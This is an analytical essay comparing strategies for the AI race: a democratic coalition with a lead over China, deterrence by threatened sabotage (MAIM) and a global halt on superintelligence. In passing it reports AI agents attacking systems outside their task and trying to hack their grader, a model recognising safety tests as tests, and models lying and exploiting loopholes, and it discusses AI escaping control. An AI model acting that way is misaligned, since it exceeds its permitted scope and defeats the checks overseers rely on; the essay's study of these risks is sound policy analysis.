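Line 2 is easier to defend here than in Aschenbrenner's version, because Amodei needs to show only a serious chance that AI defeats nuclear deterrence. But this reasoning could also count against him, because if a possible failure of deterrence justifies drastic measures, a possible failure of alignment might too. Amodei could reply that both dangers are grave and that stopping would reduce one but increase the other. That reply depends on line 4, and if line 4 fails, a mutual halt would reduce both dangers.

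Line 4 is also in tension with line 6. Amodei says that nobody could enforce a halt, yet he calls chips and chipmaking tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI and relies on governments to control where they go. If governments can control this equipment well enough to impose an embargo, a treaty should also be easier to police. He can answer that an embargo needs only the consent of the countries that make the equipment, while a treaty needs China's. This is a fair distinction, but it implies that the obstacle to a halt is mostly China's unwillingness to agree rather than the difficulty of enforcement.

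He allowed one exception in January. Although he is "generally a skeptic" about international cooperation on AI, he thought rivals might agree to stop AI from helping people make biological weapons. Treaties already ban such weapons, and "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". They presumably don't want to lose control of their AI either. The exception doesn't cover that risk, probably because a government that slows its AI gives up some of the military and economic power it was hoping for, while one that blocks help with bioweapons gives up almost nothing. The exception would therefore extend to loss of control if leaders feared it enough to give up some of that power.

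### Limits on democracies' own use of AI

In January, Amodei ranked the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second among those who might use AI to seize power. He ranked democracies so high because AI tools need very few people to operate them, which could let a government bypass its usual safeguards. He says democracies should use AI for national defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

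He treats domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as completely off limits. He warns that such surveillance could already be legal in America, because a government could record conversations in public places and use AI to work out each citizen's loyalties from them. He finds autonomous weapons harder to judge, since Ukraine and Taiwan may need them, but he mainly fears that a handful of people could command a drone army. In June he proposed banning fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and giving judges or a legal panel access to an "off switch". He would also give people facing government action a right to AI as capable as the government's.

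These proposals are much more specific than Aschenbrenner's trust in constitutional tradition, but somebody has to enforce them. Coalition members must reject repression, so in principle the others could expel a member that broke this rule. But they could hardly expel the United States, because they would depend on its companies and chips. The limits therefore bind the United States only if its own courts and legislature enforce them. A critic in Current Affairs also objects that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping to arm the American military under a president the critic considers an imperialist. Amodei could reply that he himself names democratic governments as a threat, and that disarming them would leave the worse threat, autocracies, in place. But this reply works only if the limits hold, and in January he observed that some democracies' safeguards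 were already eroding.

### How much time the lead could buy

"Lead" can mean several things. Bauschard points out that one country may have the best models while the other has more robots, factories and working applications. Amodei's buffer is a lead in model quality and chip supply.

In early 2026 the research group Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models on an index that combines many benchmarks, and found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Scher and colleagues had guessed about six months in late 2025. Such comparisons cover only released models, so the true gap may be larger if American labs are holding back their best work. It may also be shrinking. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic complained in July 2026 that Chinese companies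 were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorized distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

The gap in chips is larger. Anthropic, in its scenarios for 2028, calls the democracies' lead in computing power "substantial". Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, says the American advantage is tenfold. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many datacenters, though definitions vary and counting buildings is a crude way to measure computing power. In January Amodei said China was several years behind in its ability to make frontier chips in quantity.

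Aschenbrenner's two trends together multiply effective computation by nine each year. By a rough calculation, the tenfold advantage therefore amounts to a lead of a little over twelve months. The lead would be shorter if American companies used more of their chips to serve customers or divided them among more rival projects. The two methods thus suggest a lead of roughly half a year to a year.

That is plenty for ordinary regulation. Alexander estimates that the rules safety advocates propose would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. If this means losing 2% of effective computation, the loss amounts to about three days of progress at the same ninefold rate. The argument that safety testing would let China catch up is therefore weak.

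A real slowdown is another matter. Let G be the lead, in months of progress at the leader's normal pace. Suppose the leader slows to a fraction s of that pace while the rival moves at a fraction r. The gap closes at a rate of r − s, so the lead lasts G / (r − s) months. Over that time the leader will have delayed its own progress by

G × (1 − s) / (r − s) months.

If the rival moves at the leader's old pace, r is 1 and the delay equals G. A seven-month lead then allows seven months of delay, whether the leader stops for seven months or goes at half speed for fourteen. If chip controls hold the rival to three-quarters of that pace and the leader goes at half speed, the same lead lasts 28 months and allows 14 months of delay. If the rival is no faster than the slowed leader, the lead never runs out.

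These figures assume that the coalition uses up its entire lead and finishes level with China, whereas Amodei wants to win comfortably. They also show how much his strategy depends on chip controls. The gap has averaged seven months over several years, which suggests that China has been advancing about as fast as America despite the controls already in force. Amodei could answer that controls will matter more as training requires more chips, and that China will still be short of chips during the critical years. That prediction is plausible, but the record so far gives it little support.

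The controls also fail to keep all restricted chips out of China. Chinese companies and the Chinese military now have $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary from December. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws. In November, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access, the use of American chips over the internet without importing them. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, nevertheless accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group sets out a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them firmly, and expects a policy in between. Partly enforced controls would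 leave r close to 1.

An American slowdown might also slow China. If Chinese developers learn much of what they know from American models, they will have less to copy when American progress slows, and r will fall along with s. The essay *America First* suggested this in August 2026, after a release by the Chinese company Moonshot, and called it speculation. If it is right, a month of American caution would gain China less than a month. But this would help only until Chinese developers could do their own research with their own AI, since they would then no longer need to copy American models.

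### Tegmark and Mowshowitz on the need for control

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against the race to AGI, published the best-known attack on the entente, *The AGI Entente Delusion*, soon after *Machines of Loving Grace* appeared. He argues that the strategy harms American national security, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences, because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If that remains true, a coalition that wins the race will lose control of AGI before China does. He proposes that each country ban uncontrollable AI out of self-interest, as governments ban unsafe drugs, and keep building tools that people can control. The United States and China could then press other countries to do the same.

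Tegmark attacks line 5. If he is right, the coalition's argument fails in the same way as the argument for a race, because lines 2 to 4 no longer support building anything. Even if he thinks badly of the Chinese government, he only has to show that the coalition would probably lose control, which Amodei disputes.

The January essay gives Amodei two replies that he did not have in 2024. One is the argument about humanlike characters, which gives a reason to think that loss of control is not the default. The other is the buffer, because a coalition that slows down near the end is not in the headlong race that Tegmark describes. But this second reply depends on Amodei's view of alignment, so it can't be used to defend that view. Seven months, or even fourteen, would be valuable if alignment needed some extra testing and repair, but close to useless if it needed a scientific breakthrough.

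Tegmark's alternative requires everyone able to build AGI, including China, to believe that it is uncontrollable. A government or company that believed it could keep control would see its rivals' restraint as an opportunity. Amodei expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to run risks that American companies would try to avoid. If he is right, national self-interest would not produce the restraint that Tegmark hopes for, though better evidence of the danger might change that.

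Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, is friendlier to Amodei. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls the January essay good in many respects but says it asks for too little and is unfair to people who worry more. He finds a "slight moderation" a strangely small request if AI might kill everyone. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published in December, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

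Amodei can defend asking for so little on grounds of political feasibility. He wrote in January that even mild export controls and regulation had met strong resistance from American policymakers because AI was worth so much money, and that overreach would provoke a backlash. He also said that stronger evidence of danger would justify stronger rules. But a reader could accept his account of the politics and still conclude that the coalition will probably fail, because the measures that are politically possible may not be enough.

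He has a weaker answer to the charge that he relies on assertion. He argued in his January essay that misalignment isn't the default, but his argument mainly shows that the case for doom is unproven. Concluding that the odds of success are good also requires trusting methods that are still being developed. In November he promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise depends on Anthropic being able to detect the danger, and he had reported in January that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognize some of the company's safety tests as tests. If a dangerous model behaved well whenever it noticed a test, Anthropic might never find a reason to stop.

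### The turn towards slowing down

In September 2026 Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, in what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

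He proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

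The second step addresses a gap in the buffer argument. The lead over China belongs to the American industry as a whole, but each company competes mainly with other American companies. A company that slows down alone loses customers to a domestic rival long before China catches up. In January, Amodei had given the small example of Anthropic's filter that blocks help with bioweapons, which in some models accounts for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. Any competitor can save that money by leaving the filter out. Companies can use the lead to slow down only if they do so together, and competition law restricts agreements of that kind.

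Amodei therefore asked the US government to mediate talks between companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed common federal rules but said the work did not need to wait for an exemption. The Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported that four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies on September 18, six days after the essay appeared. The subscribers claimed that the companies' leaders had agreed to slow down and that this would give paying customers less for their money. Their evidence consists of the companies' own public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

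Whatever its merits, the lawsuit shows why Amodei wanted a waiver. Competition law is meant to prevent companies from agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and a judge has no simple way to tell a safety measure from a cartel. The plaintiffs' lawyer also warned that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between companies controlled its safety. That warning supports public control of the pace, not a faster pace. Karpf raises a similar objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees that commercial racing is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and doubts that the industry should police itself. A slowdown designed by the leading companies could preserve their lead over smaller competitors as well as over China. A waiver limited to safety talks would reduce this danger, and legislation would reduce it more. In *We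 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law with independent audits and a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own development entirely.

This contradicts the January essay less than it seems to. In January he called the idea of stopping "or even substantially slowing" AI "fundamentally untenable", and he still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Bauschard reports that the September essay lets democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over China. This is the buffer from the January essay, with a proposal for how companies could use it. He had also said in January that clearer evidence of danger might justify much more significant action, and he believes that the summer provided that evidence.

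In September Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, but a seven-month lead is too short for that if China keeps up its pace. By the formula above, a coalition going at half speed would gain one year only if China moved at no more than about 79% of the old American pace, and two years only at about 65%. In either case, the coalition would then have no lead left. So Amodei needs chip controls that work much better than the present ones, or he needs China to slow down too. The second possibility conflicts with line 4 of his argument, but he pursues it in his third step. In January he had seen some chance of global restraint on bioweapons and very little elsewhere. By September he was ready to seek it for AI in general.

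Amodei may have made China's cooperation harder to get. His September essay also urged Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and to crack down on smuggling, and Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The embargo gives China a reason to distrust any offer of joint restraint, but without it democracies would have less time if the offer failed. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes starting instead with a United Nations process on verification that includes countries outside the coalition. Amodei wants talks and export controls together, and in November he applauded the White House for taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not require either side to slow down, so it is too early to say whether China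 would accept an offer of joint restraint from a country that is trying to keep it behind.

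## The case for deterrence by threat of sabotage

Amodei hopes that chip controls will keep China behind while democracies build powerful AI carefully. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that a nuclear power would let a rival take a permanent lead. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, predicts that rivals would sabotage any state that came close to winning the race, and proposes a system of deterrence based on that threat.

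### Why a race would invite sabotage

A state racing to build superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the AI. If it keeps control, it might be as far ahead of them as the conquistadors were of the Aztecs. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect the rivals to disable the project before it finishes. Promises would not reassure them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would not be comforted by an American promise to use the technology peacefully.

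A state that expects its rivals to wreck its project may decide not to race at all. The paper's companion op-ed in TIME, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, compares this to the early Cold War, when the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly eventually gave way to mutual deterrence.

The possible responses form an escalation ladder, from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on the project's facilities to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Rivals that escalate one step at a time show the racing state how serious they are and give it chances to back down.

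Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff is already taking shape, because spies and military hackers can prepare for it without a treaty. But they don't expect it to stay stable by itself. They want governments to make the escalation ladder known in advance, discuss which projects they would find intolerable, and build datacenters far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want governments to open their projects to inspection and avoid fortifying them so heavily that rivals panic. Deterrence is one part of their strategy, which also includes keeping dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands and investing enough at home to stay competitive.

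Two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complained that the paper does not make clear whether it is predicting this standoff or recommending it. It does both, so the argument has two conclusions:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate its rivals, even nuclear powers. (Stated and argued.)
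2. A state that lost control of superintelligence would endanger its rivals as well as itself. (Stated and argued.)
3. Rivals will see a race coming and recognize the danger point in time to act. (Stated and argued.)
4. They will be able to disable the project. (Stated and argued.)
5. They will be willing to do so, even at some risk of war. (Stated and argued.)
6. The racing state will weigh the costs and give way. (Largely implied.)
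7. Any fighting will stop short of general war. (Implied, with proposals to make it likelier.)
8. Therefore states will deter one another from racing to superintelligence.
9. The alternatives are more dangerous. (Stated and argued.)
10. Therefore governments should keep AI projects open to sabotage and strengthen the standoff.

Lines 1 and 2 each give rivals a motive for sabotage, but different outcomes would satisfy each motive. A defender of the paper, commenting on the essay by Wildeford and Delaney, suggested that stealing a finished model counts as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft would calm a government that feared only domination, but not one that feared losing control of AI, since there would then be two copies to worry about.

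### The alternatives and the way out

Line 9 depends on rejecting three other strategies. One is a hands-off approach, with no government restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this would give terrorists dangerous AI along with everyone else. They also reject a monopoly, in which one state builds superintelligence first in something like a new Manhattan Project. Like Katzke and Futerman, they argue that rivals would see such a project coming and would not accept it while they could still prevent it.

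The third strategy they reject is a moratorium. They doubt that states would want one or could verify it, and they argue that without a threat of force, some state would break the agreement. This last objection applies only to a voluntary moratorium. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky called in 2023 for a moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Supporters of an enforced halt and of MAIM therefore both rely on threats against datacenters. They disagree about whether the threat should wait for an agreement, and about how far AI development may go before anyone carries out the threat.

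MAIM is meant to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, while inspections and enforceable agreements replace spying and unilateral threats. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes the hoped-for outcome as the United States and China slowly developing superintelligence together, each still able to stop the other. That would require much of the verification that Hendrycks and colleagues say a moratorium lacks. They answer that governments will not develop it until they have a strong reason to, and that mutual vulnerability would give them one. This argument about the order of events is reasonable, but it means that MAIM postpones the verification problem, and governments would have to solve it while under threat of sabotage.

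### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither had anything to gain by attacking. According to Wildeford and Delaney, this worked because a nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming, knows who is responsible, and could almost certainly still retaliate successfully after a first strike. It also helped that warheads do not launch themselves and that both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that AI lacks or may lack each of these features.

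Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. A state would disable a rival's project before it became dangerous, so the saboteur would not need to survive a first strike, and the threat could deter even if nobody could prove who had carried out the sabotage. They see a closer parallel in American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. This deals with the points about retaliation, but sabotage would still have to be timely and effective.

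The Iranian parallel is also less reassuring than when it was proposed in September 2025, because by March 2026 the United States and Iran were at war. They had other disputes besides Iran's nuclear program, so the war doesn't prove that sabotage leads to war. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and a limited campaign against a nuclear power would be much riskier.

Michael Mazarr of the research institute RAND objects to the comparison for another reason. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the Cold War peace depended on neither side being able to get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready for one. MAIM's defenders could answer that MAD also depended on vulnerability, since the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defenses, which left their cities exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to be as exposed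 as the cities were, while Mazarr wants them to be as secure as the missiles. The Cold War comparison cannot show which is right, because an AI project is both a valuable asset, like a city, and a possible weapon, like a missile.

### Recognizing the danger point

A threat works best when everyone knows what will trigger it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose the intelligence recursion as a red line because it is the most likely route to a sudden lead and a likely way to lose control. They are less concerned with other abilities here. In a March 2025 Lawfare interview, for example, Hendrycks said that AI able to help make biological weapons would be very risky in the hands of rogue actors but of less interest to a superpower.

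MIRI judged this red line too late and too vague. It left little time between an acceptable use, such as AI that writes software, and AI that could build a decisive weapon. A developer could also approach the line so gradually that no single step would justify an attack. A foreign government would have to judge the developer's progress from a distance, when even the developer often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and a model may gain abilities after its main training is over.

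Jason Ross Arnold's commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) adds that spies may be watching the wrong things. They can count chips and datacenters, but better algorithms are harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost much less than American ones. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack needlessly, or it might miss a breakthrough and never respond. If each side feared an imminent attack, each would also have a reason to strike first.

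Mazarr quotes an earlier warning, which he wrote with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also reject the claim that a recursion could be over in days or weeks, citing projections of months to years. And they argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise trigger. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks might bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down its power grid.

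The answer about poor information is convincing only if states would attack one another's projects even without a doctrine of sabotage. In that case, agreed signals and inspections can only help. Otherwise, the doctrine gives states a reason to act on bad intelligence that they might have ignored. The weakness of the power-grid example is that Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American policy, set out in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, as a reason why China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project. If an ambiguous nuclear threat protects the grid, it may protect datacenters too.

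Inspections would help with most of these problems, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when its threat applies. A state could avoid this problem by threatening to act whenever a rival refused inspection, whatever the rival was building. But it would then be threatening projects that might be harmless, and MIRI knows of no precedent for that. MIRI would rather set the red line earlier, at something outsiders can see, such as the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large datacenters. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier red lines may be needed, though MAIM resembles a halt more closely the earlier the line is set.

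### Whether sabotage would stop a project or delay it

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI is easy to disrupt. They point to exposed datacenters, lax security at most labs and a fragile supply chain for the best chips. A state could fix these weaknesses, but the time and money required would slow its project down.

The RAND critics doubted that either superpower could do enough damage. According to Mazarr, neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. MIRI points out that a developer can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the few war games that MIRI's author had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both projects continued at a slower pace.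 Those results depended on the designers' assumptions about how well sabotage works.

Whether sabotage stops an AI project or only delays it matters for deterrence. Deterrence by denial persuades a state that its attempt will fail, while deterrence by punishment persuades it that the consequences will outweigh the gains even if it succeeds. MAIM begins as denial. If sabotage only causes delays, a determined state may accept them and carry on, and its rivals would have to threaten something worse. They would then be escalating towards attacks on targets other than AI, where the danger of a wider war is greatest.

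Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr made a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or suffers a successful attack, so the threat adds little reason to stop. The objection leaves out the cost of rebuilding and the chance that the conflict spreads, but it shows how little denial alone can add. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race, because it could push that state towards less dangerous methods, force it to spend resources on protection and reveal the state's intentions if it refused to negotiate. All of this may be true, but a slower race is a more modest result than the deterrence in line 8.

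A temporary delay may still be enough for a rival that is close behind. If China feared only American domination, it could catch up by sabotaging the American project enough to delay it by about seven months, the average gap in Epoch AI's comparison. But China would have to keep building to catch up, which would give the United States the same reason to sabotage China. The two might end up in a slower, roughly level race, with neither able to dominate. That would address line 1 but not line 2, since either country could still lose control. Russia, which is much further behind, would gain little from a short delay. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that countries like Russia might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' AI.

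### Who would back down

Governments regard training AI as normal and bombing another country's datacenters as outrageous. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM would require those attitudes to change quickly. Leaders would have to be very confident that a rival was about to dominate them, even though the weapons they feared did not yet exist. Even then, China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

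Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms follow strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Intelligence agencies and military hackers already spy on rivals and prepare attacks, so the first steps of escalation would need no change of doctrine. RAND's complaint is that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", but they say that description fits a bid for total dominance better than an attempt to prevent one. A state that believed it was building superintelligence for everyone's benefit would probably disagree and treat sabotage as aggression.

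The threatened state also has to respond sensibly. MIRI notes that its leaders need not be perfectly rational, but they must pay attention to costs and benefits. Leaders who dislike risk might give up a project that had a good chance of ending in failure or war. But leaders who thought that coming second meant subjugation might accept risks they would normally refuse. Domestic politics could also make it harder to back down. Delaney suggests that an American president who gave in to China might look weak, but could describe the decision as a response to America's own safety concerns.

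Delaney offers rough odds for the whole sequence, taking China as the saboteur and the United States as the leader. The chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless is about 70%. If it does, there is a 60% chance that it will sabotage American AI enough to cause at least six months' delay. If that happens, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives

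0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%.

The same figures imply a less welcome result. The chance that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States does *not* back down is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 17%.

These are one person's guesses, and a refusal to back down need not lead to war, because the United States might rebuild instead. They also leave out the possibility that the United States foresees the outcome and so never starts racing, which is how deterrence works at its best. Still, judging by these guesses, anyone who thinks MAIM could plausibly succeed should also take its failure seriously.

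The ladder is supposed to limit that danger, because early, minor attacks would serve as a warning to the racing state before anything worse happened. That purpose is hard to reconcile with the claim by Hendrycks and Khoja that MAIM does not depend on attribution. Anonymous sabotage can delay a project, but the victim can't learn from it whose red line it has crossed or what would make the attacks stop, and might even blame the wrong country. A saboteur who wants the attack to serve as a warning has to be recognized, which creates a risk of retaliation.

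### Exposed or protected projects

Critics of MAIM have proposed alternatives that would change what governments build. Under Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while watching them closely and investing enough not to fall far behind. Each would also disperse and fortify its AI infrastructure and prepare its society for disruption. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026), also published by RAND, likewise recommends a more resilient AI industry and better defenses against AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down.

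Mazarr bases his plan on a different forecast, that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others. New discoveries would still need testing and new weapons would still need factories, so no country would suddenly dominate the rest. If he is right, MAIM risks a war to prevent a sudden dominance that would not have happened anyway. If an intelligence recursion instead gives one country an overwhelming lead within months, the promises of restraint in his plan will be hard to keep, and well-protected datacenters will make the leader harder to stop. Mazarr and MAIM's proponents agree that countries should have better information about each other's projects, and much of their disagreement over protecting datacenters is about the speed of takeoff.

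Values also matter. Delaney compares a nuclear war caused by sabotage, a negotiated slowdown and an American race that China does nothing to stop. Ranking them requires a view of how bad nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve alignment with and without extra time, and how good a future shared with China would be compared with one dominated by the United States. Someone who prefers MAIM should want remote datacenters and cybersecurity below the highest level, so that China can see what is happening and has less need of missiles. Someone who prefers an American race should want fortified, dispersed datacenters and a promise to retaliate severely. Delaney recommends research on verification and alignment in either case.

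### The premises tested against 2026

In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. The attacks show that datacenters are vulnerable and that a government at war will hit them. They are weak evidence for MAIM, however, because the war had already begun, the targets were cloud facilities in third countries, and there is no sign that Iran was trying to stop a bid for superintelligence. No state is publicly known to have attacked a rival's datacenter for that reason.

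Washington's policy debate now includes a proposal to consider preventive strikes on Chinese datacenters if China came close to AGI first, but this is still some way from an official threat. Mazarr finds that American officials expect to stay ahead, and that most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual contest in which applications matter as much as the best model. So neither government's stated policy yet shows the "default" standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that no project has crossed the line that would provoke sabotage, or that any sabotage so far has been covert.

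That line is becoming harder to locate. Hendrycks and Khoja use the term "intelligence recursion" only for fully autonomous research, not for research in which AI assists people. By September 2026 Amodei was reporting that AI had drastically sped up progress by helping to build its successors. If people still direct the work, developers have not crossed the red line. But a foreign intelligence service would have to determine how much those people decide, and the developers might disagree about it. AI development seems to be approaching the line gradually, as MIRI and IAPS warned it could.

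AI projects that aim only to match older models are becoming harder to sabotage, because the number of chips they need falls by about two-thirds each year, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A company trying to build the world's most capable AI still needs enormous datacenters, and Delaney describes computing power as very centralized. MAIM is therefore likely to work better against the leader than against a state that wants to reach a fixed, dangerous level of ability a few years later. If governments take RAND's advice and disperse their datacenters, the leader will become harder to stop too.

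AI has also made cyberattacks easier. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (2024), in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, judged that AI would almost certainly make attacks more frequent and more damaging over the next two years. Models with strong hacking abilities, such as Anthropic's Mythos, have since appeared. This supports the claim that AI helps attackers, but it is much weaker evidence that a state could disable a rival's AI project. The agency expected the threat to come mainly from improved versions of existing techniques. An intruder can profit from breaching any careless company among thousands, whereas a saboteur has to get into a particular project and keep it from recovering. Developers can also use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

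More frequent cybercrime could also make the lower rungs of the escalation ladder harder to use. A lab that criminals attack every week may not notice that one intrusion was a warning from a foreign government, or it may mistake an ordinary crime for one.

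## The case for a global halt on superintelligence

Under MAIM, each government decides for itself when a rival's AI project has become intolerable. Supporters of a halt want governments to agree on a limit in advance and to set it far below superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Supporters of a halt argue that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, and that even a 10% chance of this is too high.

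### Why it would not matter who builds it

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that many different goals could lead an AI to produce outputs that score well in training, and that developers can't see which ones it has acquired. They compare training to natural selection, which favored people who liked sweet, energy-rich food. Those people's descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. A superintelligence would also have options that its training never covered, and its choices among them might have little to do with what its developers had rewarded.

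Scher and colleagues write that such an AI could cause human extinction either deliberately, to stop people from building a competing AI, or as a side effect of pursuing goals unrelated to human survival. They expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only when AI is so capable that people could not recover from a failure. They also doubt that developers are ready, because easier problems remain unsolved. Users can still trick models into giving answers that developers try to block, and models lie and exploit loopholes in their tasks.

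American and Chinese developers use much the same methods, so if this is right, neither country would control what it built. A government that cared only about its own power would have as much reason to stop as one that cared about humanity. Written out, the argument is roughly this:

1. Superintelligence may arrive within years. (Stated. MIRI's team sees a significant chance of smarter-than-human AI before 2030.)
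2. Present methods cannot reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend. (Stated and argued.)
3. A superintelligence with other goals would probably escape control and kill everyone, whoever built it. (Stated and argued.)
4. Researchers will not solve this problem in time if development continues. (Stated and argued.)
5. They could solve it if they had much longer, perhaps decades. (Largely implied.)
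6. Extinction would be far worse than doing without superintelligence for that long. (Largely implied.)
7. States can verify that others have stopped. (Stated and argued.)
8. American and Chinese leaders will agree to stop once they understand the danger, and together they can make everyone else stop. (Stated as a prediction.)
9. Therefore states should halt work towards superintelligence until they can show that it is safe.

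The step from line 2 to line 3 is the most disputed. The comparison with evolution shows that training can produce unexpected goals, but not that most unexpected goals are deadly. Developers can also test a model and train it again, which has no equivalent in evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that few goals would let people survive if a superintelligence pursued them to the limit, and that tests on weaker models may not reveal what a stronger one would do. Amodei's view that models pick up humanlike characters from their training is a reason to doubt the claim about goals, but a weaker response to the claim about tests.

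### When a 10% chance is enough

Scher and colleagues share this pessimism but do not try to defend it fully, because they think it is enough for their proposal that success at alignment is "far from guaranteed". They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents put the chance lower, and nobody can calculate it reliably. But governments impose strict rules on nuclear power to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

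The 10% argument is easier to believe, but it gives a government that expects to win less reason to stop. Suppose a country is sure to win the race if it keeps control of its AI. Let V be the value of victory compared with a mutual halt, L the badness of losing control, and p the chance of losing it. The country does better by racing when (1 − p) × V is greater than p × L, that is, when

V / L > p / (1 − p).

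If p, the chance of extinction, is 10%, the country will race if it thinks victory is more than one-ninth as good as extinction is bad. If p is 95%, it will race only if it thinks victory is more than 19 times as good as extinction is bad. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument should therefore persuade almost any government that accepts their premises not to race, whatever its values. A confident leader who accepts only the 10% argument would still be tempted to race and to cheat on a treaty.

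Someone who supports a halt because of a 10% risk also has to compare it with milder policies. If a cautious coalition could reduce the risk from 10% to 2%, the further benefit of a halt would have to outweigh its additional drawbacks. Someone who thinks that no amount of ordinary care would help doesn't need to make this comparison.

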